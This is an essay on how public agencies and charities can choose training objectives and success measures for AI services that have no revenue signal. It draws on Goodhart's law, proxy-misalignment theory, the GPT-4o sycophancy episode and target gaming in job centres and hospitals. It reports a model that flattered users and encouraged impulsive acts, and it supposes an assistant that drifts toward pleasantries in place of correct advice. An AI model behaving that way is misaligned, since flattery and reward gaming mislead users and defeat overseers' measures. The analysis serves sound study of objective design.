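# Specifying objectives for AI models deployed without a revenue signal

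## What does revenue tell an AI developer, and what is missing without it?

Developers train an AI system to raise some quantity, such as the share of its answers that human judges prefer. Later they need another quantity to judge whether the system was worth building, and for a company that is ultimately its income. Public agencies, charities and publicly funded laboratories also build and run AI systems, and many of them give the results away. Each has a mission, such as healthier mothers or an informed public, but usually no single figure that rises when the mission goes well. AI governance therefore includes the problem of how such organisations should choose what to train for and how they can find out whether they chose well. This problem draws on economics and public administration as much as on machine learning.

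Comparing two services shows what a developer learns from revenue. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, had more than 100 million paying subscribers among about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Bharat-VISTAAR is a farm advice service that India's agriculture minister launched in February 2026, according to the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR, 2026). Farmers call a toll-free number and ask a voice assistant named Bharati about sowing, fertiliser or crop disease (Zee Business, *What is Bharat-VISTAAR?*). If ChatGPT's answers get worse, some subscribers cancel within the month and OpenAI sees the loss in its accounts. The ministry's accounts don't change when a farmer loses part of a crop because Bharati's fertiliser advice was useless.

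### What the money does

A revenue signal is income from sales, subscriptions or advertising, used as feedback on whether a system is worth having. Developers receive it continuously, without having to commission a survey, and a bad release leads to cancellations within weeks.

Revenue also combines benefit and cost in one number. Suppose a subscriber renews at $20 a month. She has considered everything she cares about, including speed, accuracy, irritation and what else the money would buy, and decided that the service is worth at least $20 to her. If it costs $8 to serve her, the company is producing something worth more than it uses up, and it knows this without having to decide how many saved minutes make up for one wrong answer. The $20 is only a lower bound, since she might have paid $200. But because she could have left, her renewal is more credible than a polite answer to a questionnaire.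 Together, such decisions also determine whether the product survives. Investors can keep an unprofitable product going for years, but they too are betting on future income.

OpenAI's account of its own aims relies on revenue as a signal. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it expects people whom the product helps to choose to pay, a point The Decoder also drew from the announcement. A company's description of its motives is weak evidence of how it behaves, but the reasoning is sound, because a firm that can check time spent against subscriptions doesn't have to trust time spent as a guide.

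Revenue also misleads, because it counts only people who can pay. About eleven in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, and revenue figures alone don't show which of them lack the money and which think the paid version is worth less than its price. A smallholder whose season depends on a correct pest diagnosis may be able to pay less for it than an office worker would pay for tidier emails. Relying on revenue also disadvantages small markets, even rich ones. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, note that ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish and other Nordic languages, and they give Sweden's own language model, GPT-SW3, as an example of direct public provision.

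Revenue also depends on what payers notice. A fluent wrong answer earns as much as a right one if the damage appears months later or falls on somebody else, and some subscribers will pay for flattery. Revenue is therefore itself a measurable proxy for a goal that nobody can measure directly or in time. A deployer without it lacks a measure that is useful but has known faults.

### Payer, user and beneficiary

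In the simplest subscription, one person pays for the service, uses it and benefits from it. Advertising already separates these roles. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's advertising income had reached a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after the advertisements began, and said they helped keep the free version available. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers in 83 countries were using the platform, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. These advertisers buy access to people who are making decisions, and whether those people end up better off matters to them only so far as it keeps people using ChatGPT. Revenue is still weakly linked to users' benefit, because OpenAI loses the advertising income from a user who leaves.

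Even that link disappears when a service has a funder, meaning a government, foundation or body of fee-payers that pays for it on others' behalf. The Indian state pays for Bharati, and a farmer makes the call. The beneficiaries, the people the service is meant to help, include the farmer and a household that never uses the phone. The beneficiaries of an advice line for pregnant women include their unborn children. When a caller gives up on such a line, the funder loses no income and may even save money, since every call costs something to answer. The funder learns how the service is doing mainly from reports, usually written by the organisation that runs it.

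Those reports tend to be full of usage figures: clicks, calls, queries, listening time, return visits. When a service is free, usage is weak evidence of its worth. A call shows that the caller expected it to be worth a few minutes, and perhaps that there was nobody else to ask. Kisan Sarathi, an older Indian farm advice platform, had 29.5 million registered farmers in June 2026, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). Some 28.9 million of them had signed up by visiting a local farm science centre, and 21,517 through the mobile app. The platform had handled 1.92 million queries since July 2021, or about one for every fifteen registered farmers in almost five years. It had also issued 21,900 advisories, which can benefit farmers who never ask anything, so these figures could come from a very good service or a nearly useless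 one.

Rising numbers are no easier to interpret. The headline *Farmers' trust in 'Agriculture Call Centre' grows, calls top 92,000 annually* (Shahriar, 2026) presents the volume of calls to a government line in Bangladesh as a sign of trust. It may be, but a bad year for pests would also produce more calls. So would publicity like the kind India's Ministry of Cooperation gave Bharati in October (Indian Cooperative, *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice*, 2026).

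The people behind these services often know this. NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from the Indian government's policy think tank, reports that experts at the International Water Management Institute think success will lie in better decisions, smaller losses and safer livelihoods. Those are outcomes, meaning changes in people's lives rather than use of a product. But the same page lists "140M+ farmers connected" under the heading of impact. It also estimates that India has 110 million land-owning farmers. Tenants and labourers may account for the difference, but four months after launching in two languages, the service can hardly have advised 140 million people. The figure looks more like the number it could reach.

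### Who works without a revenue signal

A non-commercial deployer is a public body, charity or publicly funded project that puts an AI system into use without earning income from it. Government departments are one kind, with Bharati as the example. Public broadcasters such as the BBC in Britain and ZDF in Germany use algorithms to recommend programmes, and each has a remit, a set of duties given by law or charter. Among charities, ARMMAN in India sends recorded health advice by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, and has used AI to choose which of them should get a live call from staff, while the non-profit Digital Green offers farmers an advice chatbot called FarmerChat. Some publicly funded groups, such as the Swiss universities behind Apertus, build general language models, which other organisations use in ways the builders may never hear about.

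Few of these bodies are completely free of financial pressure. British households can lawfully stop paying the BBC's licence fee if they give up live television and the BBC's streaming service, so the BBC has reason to worry about losing viewers. German households must pay their broadcasting contribution whether they watch or not, and the pressure there comes through the state parliaments that must agree to the rate. Tan and colleagues suggest that AI models may come to resemble a lighthouse that shipowners support through compulsory "light dues". The shipowners benefit from the lighthouse, but they cannot withhold their dues if it is badly placed.

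Charities need their grants renewed. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study, recommends that funders tie funding, procurement and renewal to periodic reporting on outcomes. That would make renewal a better signal, though still a coarse one. A renewal is a single decision about a whole project, made every year or few years by somebody who does not use the service. A change of minister can also end a project that was working well.

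Advocates of "public AI" want many more systems of this sort. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, define the idea by three properties: open and accessible components, functions that serve stated public goals, and public control, which can mean oversight, funding or outright production. They set out six levels of publicness. Privately run platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, are near the bottom. OLMo, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is one level below the top because it relies on commercial computing, and Spain's ALIA, built with public data and public machines, is at the top. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, also called *Public AI*, adds that the aim should be to create public value and reduce dependence on dominant firms rather than to compete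 with commercial systems. Tan and colleagues put more weight on funding the stages after a model's first training, including the cost of running it for users, because a model that anyone may download is of little use to people without the hardware or skill to run it.

These definitions specify who should own and oversee a system, but they give much less guidance on what to train it to do, beyond requiring somebody to state a public purpose. Stinckwich and colleagues found that openness by itself does not guarantee that society benefits. Tan and colleagues cite the public institutions that produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope to answer the objection that public AI will be inefficient and prone to capture by special interests. This answer is only partly convincing, because advice to a farmer has no built-in test of quality like the one GPS had. Engineers could check whether GPS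 placed a receiver within a few metres of its true position without knowing whether anyone would pay for it.

### Three decisions

A non-commercial deployer has to choose a training target, a measure of success and who has authority over values. These three decisions are easily confused. The training target is the quantity that developers optimise the system to raise. The measure of success is what the deployer and its funder use afterwards to judge whether the system did any good. Authority over values is the right to decide what counts as a good answer when reasonable people disagree. For Bharati, the target might be agreement with ICAR's recommended farming practices, and the measure might be crop losses in districts that use the line. Neither choice determines whether the assistant should favour the highest expected yield or the crop least likely to fail, and the ministry, the agronomists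 and the farmers could well disagree about that. A company faces the same three decisions, but income partly settles each one by default. Income provides a measure of success and exposes a badly chosen target, and customers who can leave put some limit on the owners' authority.

Training works in much the same way for everyone. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which sets the billions of internal numbers called its parameters. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answers written by agronomists. Developers may then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. To get these scores, people or another AI compare two answers to the same question and pick the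 better one. Since nobody can grade millions of answers by hand, developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the graders. In the standard version, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that graders prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). If the scores are equal, graders are equally likely to choose either answer, and if A scores two points higher, they choose it about 88 per cent of the time. The deployer can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and steers the model without changing its parameters. For a small charity that rents a commercial model, the prompt may be the only one of these tools it can use.

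Choosing graders is a choice about values, which is one reason Sieker and colleagues want public debate to cover who supplies and governs such preference data. Income makes a poor training reward because a subscriber decides whether to renew after hundreds of answers, and nobody can trace that decision to any one of them. But OpenAI can train on graders' preferences and then use renewals and cancellations to learn something about whether those preferences were worth training on. The ministry behind Bharati could hire graders and train the same way, but it would see no cancellations if their preferences were a bad guide to what helps on a small rain-fed plot. Someone would have to check the harvest to find out.

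## Why not simply train the system to be used more?

Checking harvests is slow and expensive, whereas every call to Bharati can leave a record. India's agriculture ministry could train the assistant to give answers that lead farmers to call again, and judge the service by how many do. Social media companies have built ranking systems in much the same way, and the arguments for copying them are stronger than critics tend to acknowledge.

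### The case for usage

A service has to be used to help anyone. Agronomists who grade answers only for accuracy may approve a voice assistant that talks like a textbook, and farmers will hang up on it before hearing the fertiliser dose. The ministry could see the hang-ups within days. A yield survey might never reveal the problem, because farmers who hung up early would have much the same yields as farmers who never called.

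Usage data are also plentiful and easy to collect. An advice line that takes 20,000 calls a day can try two versions of its opening question, each on half the callers. If 52 per cent of callers stay on the line with one version and 50 per cent with the other, one day's calls will usually be enough to detect the difference. A harvest comes only once or twice a year, depends on rain and seed as well as advice, and cannot be used to reward each of thousands of answers separately.

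Ignoring usage can also be paternalistic, meaning it overrides people's choices for their own good. Economists call the wants people show by their choices "revealed preferences". *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes ranking by engagement, the industry's word for usage, as an attempt to satisfy these preferences. If farmers ring mostly to ask about market prices, an official who steers them towards soil health needs some reason to think he understands their interests better than they do. A public body that never looks at what people choose may end up serving its own staff's tastes.

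These are good reasons for a deployer to watch usage. Training a system to increase it is riskier, because training reinforces whatever raises the number, including behaviour that doesn't help callers. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### Ten units of effort

An invented example shows how a good measure can become misleading. Suppose a team divides ten units of effort between *x*, work that brings callers back, and *y*, work that makes the answers correct. The true value of the service is √x + 2√y. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, and the 2 gives correct answers twice the weight.

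| Effort on return visits (x) | Effort on correct answers (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.32 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The best split is the one at which another unit would add the same value on either side. That requires 1/(2√x) = 1/√y, so *y* must be four times *x*, which gives *x* = 2 and *y* = 8. A team that optimises only for return visits ends at *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, with less than half the value of the best split.

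Return visits and true value rise together between the first two rows. An analyst who studied the service in that period would correctly report that visits were a good proxy for value, but this would stop being true once the team acted on it for long enough. The early losses are also easy to miss. Moving from 2 units on visits to 5 lowers true value by only 0.36, while moving from 9 to 10 lowers it by 1.84. Optimising correct answers alone gives a true value of 6.32, so the choice of objective still matters for a team that can pursue only one.

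Training can lead a model to neglect correct answers, even though no team would decide that it should. A caller will listen for perhaps a minute, and the assistant can fill that minute with the dose and the warning about rain or with pleasantries that make people want to call again. If only a repeat call earns a reward, training will gradually favour the pleasantries.

### What the target leaves out

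Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. They describe the world by a set of attributes, all of which people value, and give an AI system a target that covers only some of them. They assume resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise forever. They also assume that people always prefer more of each attribute, that the target never changes, and that the system maximizes it.

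If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the system could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into an attribute that the target covers, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. The 10 and 0 in the table are an example.

How much harm this does depends on two further conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that, for any given level of welfare, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. They also require the lowest possible value of some attribute the target omits to be low enough. Under these conditions, optimising the target eventually pushes welfare below any given level. In the ten-unit example, the value stops falling at 3.16 because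 effort on correct answers cannot go below zero. Farm advice probably has a lower floor, since a farmer who applies the wrong dose of pesticide can end up worse off than one who never called.

The paper's example is a content recommender with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers put the first two in the target because those are easier to measure. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly, whichever pair of attributes they choose.

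The assumption of relentless optimisation towards a fixed target is the easiest to dispute. Training runs end, and developers change their minds about targets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make a remedy out of this second fact. At regular intervals a person looks at the state of the world and resets the target to cover the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the extra welfare from a unit of resources spent there. At the even split in the table, the sensitivity is about 0.45 for correct answers and 0.22 for visits, so the team should aim at correct answers until it reaches 2 and 8, where both stand at 0.35. The method is guaranteed to improve matters only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the resets. (Their other remedy is to forbid the system to alter anything the target omits, which they concede is hard to put into practice.)

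Resetting the target also requires someone who can observe the results. A ministry that trains the system on calls because it can't observe harvests has no basis for the reset.

An objective that includes everything that matters can still fail if it also gives a small reward for an intermediate step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that is accurate everywhere except at an intermediate stage, where it adds a bonus worth a twentieth of the final goal. Reaching the goal earns far more but commits the system to a long stretch with little reward. When that stretch is long enough, the system earns more per unit of time by staying at the intermediate stage permanently. A call to an advice line is such a stage. If a good harvest comes once a year and each daily call earns a twentieth of the harvest's reward, a year of calls earns about eighteen times as much as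 the harvest.

### Paying people for what can be measured

Economists had found the same problem with human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

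Holmstrom and Milgrom show when the opponents are right with the example of a builder renovating a house. He divides his time between finishing punctually, which the owner can measure, and care over details, which she can't. Without some care, the job is worthless to her. How hard he finds the work depends only on his total hours, and he is content to work up to a certain number without a bonus. On a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides those hours, so the owner can ask for a sensible split and get it. If she pays even a small bonus for punctuality, he does better to spend all his hours on that and none on care. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

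The result depends on the builder being able to move time freely between tasks, on the unmeasured task being essential, and on the builder being willing to do some work unprompted. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a bonus is easier to justify when the tasks support each other. If drilling arithmetic made it easier for a teacher to teach reasoning, paying for arithmetic scores would do less damage and might help.

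This advice applies most directly to the people who run an AI service, whose promotion may depend on call volumes. Public agencies that set numerical targets for their staff encountered this problem well before machine learning. The advice has to be adapted for the model, because a model that receives the same reward for every answer learns nothing from that reward. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is to leave usage out of the reward and fine-tune on answers written by agronomists.

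Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong incentives for the first cannot draw effort from the second. Developers can do this with software more easily than managers can with people.

### Twitter's ranking and ChatGPT's ratings

These results are about models of the world, so a deployer might ask how much usage and benefit differ in practice. Milli and colleagues measured one such gap on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about every post, in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

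Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But participants rated the posts it chose only 0.06 standard deviations better than the chronological ones, and they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations worse. A standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers around their average. The posts it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and reading them lowered people's opinion of that side.

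The small positive figure means that, across all subjects, usage was weakly but positively related to what people said they wanted. It failed as a guide on politics, which a public broadcaster can hardly treat as a side issue. The audit also covers only one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that experiments lasting up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on polarisation. Their audit therefore shows what the algorithm selected, but provides much less evidence about lasting damage.

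Asking people what they want also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by participants' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because posts from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A broadcaster with a duty to present a range of views would therefore reduce anger but present a narrower range. However, the study had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have contained more civil disagreement.

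OpenAI had trouble with a reward based on users' approval rather than their usage. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including an additional training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each answer. These ratings were useful, since a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

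OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent this. Its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because those users had responded well. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier account, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

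This is a company's early diagnosis of its own mistake, and it does not isolate how much the buttons contributed. But it does show that a company with revenue can still choose a bad training target. Revenue had little time to reveal the error, because OpenAI recognised it within two days from early usage, user feedback and internal monitoring. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users who could complain, and a rural health line cannot count on that. The company has since committed to blocking a release on qualitative grounds even when trials with users look good. A charity could adopt that rule at little cost, for instance by giving an experienced midwife a veto.

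### Practice marks and exam marks

Education offers cleaner evidence, because a school can take the AI away and set an exam. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, an experiment that assigns people to groups by chance, with nearly a thousand high school students. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the trial was run. About fifty classes at a school in Turkey had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, the teacher gave a lesson, and the students practised and then sat an exam without books or laptops. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, whose hidden instructions contained the correct solutions and told the model to give hints instead of answers.

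GPT Base raised practice marks by 48 per cent compared with the textbook group but lowered exam marks by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127 per cent and had little effect on exam marks. A school that looked only at practice marks would have bought both products, although the exam results gave it a reason to reject GPT Base and no clear reason to pay for GPT Tutor. A satisfaction survey wouldn't have helped, because students with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better.

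GPT Base was right only 51 per cent of the time, but there is some evidence that its errors were not the only cause of the damage and that today's much stronger models could also do harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the correct solution to every fraction problem in advance, let some participants use it, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, participants who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these, against 74 per cent in the control group. That comparison was flawed because the screening had removed more weak participants from the control group. In a second experiment with 667 recruits, the researchers screened everyone with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent.

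Accurate answers therefore did not remove the harm, though the better experiment found much less of it. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. Some evidence covers longer periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial of 120 students in which those with unrestricted chatbot access scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform and linked generative AI to less study time and less knowledge gained, although the students were not randomly assigned.

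The most awkward result for training on usage comes from a working paper by Andy Tao Li, De Liu and Teng Ye, which the blog post *The Answer Machine* reviews. In a trial with 583 students on analytics courses, standard ChatGPT raised practice scores by about 7 points and lowered exam scores by about 4, compared with a search engine. A version told to guide students and withhold the final answer raised exam scores by about 9. Students rated the guided version as more useful and better for learning, but used the standard version 12.9 per cent more. A developer who kept whichever version attracted more use would have kept the one that lowered exam scores. The post misstates the researchers' names at one point, so its figures call for some caution, but the harm it reports from the standard version is consistent with what Bastani and colleagues found.

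This weakens the charge of paternalism. The students' survey answers and their behaviour showed different preferences, so a deployer who follows the survey is still doing what the students said they wanted. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a similar conflict among people learning chess. Those who could ask for AI help whenever they liked relied on it too much, compared with a group whose help the system rationed, even when they were learning for pleasure. But the charge still has some merit. The guided version of ChatGPT helped students who already knew the subject more than those who did not, and a beginner who is refused an answer may just be stuck.

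Other experiments found that ordinary chatbots help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed ChatGPT scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and 0.27 higher a week later. Few had it draft their answers. More often they had it explain difficult concepts, and they spent the time saved on reading and searching. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking?*, which pools 29 experiments and quasi-experiments, found an average gain of about 0.61 standard deviations. For students who were poor at managing their own study, the gain was only 0.28. The average is less reliable than it looks because the quasi-experiments lack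 random assignment.

*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) adds a physics trial in which a purpose-built AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active classroom teaching, and concludes that the evidence does not support a universal claim in either direction. That seems right, and it counts against usage as a target. A student can know more or less after half an hour with a chatbot, depending on the task and what she asks for, but the usage log records the same half hour either way.

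How much of this applies to other services depends on each service's mission. A tutor is supposed to leave people able to manage without it, but a farmer with diseased rice wants the crop to survive. If Bharati gives him the right treatment every season, it may not matter that he never learns to diagnose the disease himself.

### When more use is a fair target

Usage can be a reasonable training target when extra use causes the intended outcome and the system cannot increase use in ways that don't. A clinic's reminder service comes close to meeting these conditions. If the reminder brings a parent to a vaccination appointment, the child gets the vaccine, so attendance is a fairly reliable measure of vaccinations.

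Both requirements can fail without anyone noticing. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which making requests for AI help cheaper led people to request more of it. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, so the extra use did not build skill. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested a rule that encouraged students to get three exercises right in a row, which sounds much closer to measuring learning than counting clicks does. More students managed it, but the rule by itself did not improve their results on a later test, so students can evidently get three in a row right without learning that lasts.

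A deployer can close off some of these routes by limiting what the algorithm controls. Suppose agronomists write a pest warning and fix its wording, and the algorithm chooses only when to call. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's separation of jobs. Every farmer who listens hears the same warning, so raising the number who listen also raises the number warned. If the algorithm could also rewrite the message, it might favor shorter, more cheerful versions that hold people's attention better, including ones that leave out the name of the pest. Even with fixed wording, farmers have to act on what they hear. This gap between listening and acting also matters for ARMMAN, which uses listening as a target in maternal health.

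Where the system also controls the content, usage works better as a minimum than as something to maximise. In the ten-unit example, a team that reserves two units for return visits and puts the rest into correct answers gets the full 7.07. If it guesses badly and reserves five, it still gets 6.71, more than twice the result of maximising visits. But the team then needs a way to score answers for correctness, and agronomists' time for this costs more than call logs.

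## What happened when public agencies and charities were managed by numbers?

Governments and donors have faced this choice between easy counts and judgement that takes more work for decades, and have often picked the counts. Job centres in the United States, hospitals in England and charities funded by donations all worked under numerical targets. Economists later obtained unusually good data on the job centres and hospitals. The targets worked badly in the job centres but rather well in some of the hospitals, despite a lot of cheating.

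### Job centres in the United States

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 paid for more than 600 local centres that trained poor and unemployed people. The Act required the centres to serve both those who could benefit from training and those who most needed it. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) point out in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that these may be different people. Officials scored each centre on its trainees' jobs and wages on the day they left and 13 weeks later. A centre that reached the required level received extra money for its next group of trainees, but staff could not take any of it as a bonus.

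Such scores record the level of an outcome, whether or not the programme caused it. Suppose an experienced bookkeeper leaves the programme for a $9-an-hour job she would have found anyway, while a man who would otherwise have had no work leaves for a job at $6 an hour. The bookkeeper adds more to the centre's score, even though the programme did nothing for her. The programme's impact on a person is the difference between their outcome with it and the outcome they would have had without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers need a comparison group to estimate the impact.

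Officials had sensible reasons to measure outcome levels instead of impact. Heckman and colleagues explain that managers need feedback within months, whereas an impact study takes years, costs far more than tallying office records and usually leads to disputes about methods. But early earnings can be misleading, because good training can lower them at first. A trainee who goes on to college, for example, earns less the next year but more for decades afterwards.

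Researchers could check the scores using a large experiment at 16 of the centres. The experiment randomly assigned accepted applicants to the programme or to a control group that could not join for 18 months, and surveyed people about 18 and 30 months after assignment. Such an experiment gives average impacts for groups but not for individuals, so *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by facts recorded beforehand, such as schooling, race, welfare receipt and training centre. For each group, it calculated the programme's impact and the average score on each official measure. If the scores were a good guide, groups with higher scores would show larger impacts, and the numbers below would be clearly positive.

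| Official measure | Women, impact on earnings over 18 months ($) | Women, 30 months ($) | Men, 18 months ($) | Men, 30 months ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage on leaving, per extra $1 | −578 (304) | −1,730 (1,281) | +465 (395) | −1,406 (1,653) |
| Weekly earnings 13 weeks later, per extra $1 | −4 (9) | −12 (37) | +7 (7) | −21 (32) |
| Employment on leaving, from nobody to everybody | −118 (942) | −2,066 (3,929) | +2,543 (1,385) | +3,674 (5,869) |
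| Employment 13 weeks later, from nobody to everybody | +1,513 (1,482) | −1,873 (6,237) | +2,579 (2,487) | +18,716 (9,842) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors, which show how uncertain each estimate is. Every estimate in the table is less than about twice its standard error, so any of them could easily be due to chance. The top left figure is close to that threshold. Among women, a group whose average wage on leaving was $1 an hour higher gained $578 less from the programme over 18 months, which would be a large difference, since most women gained only about $800. The best results for the official measures came from men's employment. A group of men with ten percentage points more in work after 13 weeks gained about $1,900 more over 30 months.

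Heckman and colleagues conclude that the scores predicted impacts very poorly and that higher scores sometimes went with smaller impacts. The evidence for poor prediction is stronger than the evidence for this reversal. No measure explained more than an eighth of the variation in impacts between groups, on either earnings or employment. Waiting 13 weeks before measuring usually weakened the link between scores and impacts, so later measurements are not necessarily better.

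Four of the six similar studies they review reached much the same conclusion, and the other two had mixed results. The most favourable result came from a project that trained welfare recipients for a single occupation, home health aide. Its trainees resembled one another, received the same service and probably did little further study, so their early earnings were more likely to reflect the training's effect.

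Centres tried to improve their scores in ways that raised nobody's earnings. *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) describes centres that enrolled people only after they had found a job, kept jobless participants in dead-end "job clubs", and released poor performers on the dates that would hurt their figures least.

### Picking the easy cases

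Critics of JTPA complained most about "cream skimming", or choosing applicants who will produce a good score over those who will gain most. Caseworkers did some of this, though they said they paid little attention to the performance standards. It seems to have reduced the program's benefit only slightly.

Heckman and colleagues estimated the gains by assuming that the programme did not change people's order in the earnings ranking. They could then compare the middle earner among trainees with the middle earner in the control group, and do the same at every other rank. Women in the lowest fifth had no earnings in either group, so they gained nothing. Above them, the gain was fairly steady at around $800 until the highest tenth, where it was larger. If nearly everyone above the lowest fifth gains the same amount, choosing the easiest cases among them wastes very little. Reserving places for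 the lowest fifth would have reduced the total gain. The results for men were similar but less precise.

This result doesn't show that cream skimming was fair, since the law also gave weight to need. The result also depends on the assumption about rankings, which the experiment could not test. A second method avoids that assumption, but its estimates were too imprecise to confirm or contradict the result. Still, caseworkers could hardly have chosen much better, because other studies found that they cannot predict who will gain.

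A target can also do harm that does not show up in later data. Heckman and colleagues give an invented example with two groups of trainees. Classroom training would benefit each person in group A by 100 and each person in group B by 30, while help with job hunting would benefit anyone by 40. A centre that aims to maximise benefit teaches group A and helps group B look for work, for a total benefit of 140 for one person from each group. Once officials score the centre on quick employment, it gives everyone help with job hunting, and the total falls to 80. A researcher who later compares the groups finds equal scores and equal gains, and cannot detect the loss. If the standards instead made staff work harder for everyone, impacts would rise in every group, and the comparison would miss that benefit too.

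### Waiting times in England

From 2001 to 2005 the British government gave each hospital in England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) a yearly rating of zero to three stars, and it soon rated ambulance services too. The ratings drew on about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets", mostly for waiting times, counted far more than the rest. The health secretary called the first 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the system as "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet planning.

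Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Three of 32 services did in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 did four years later. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

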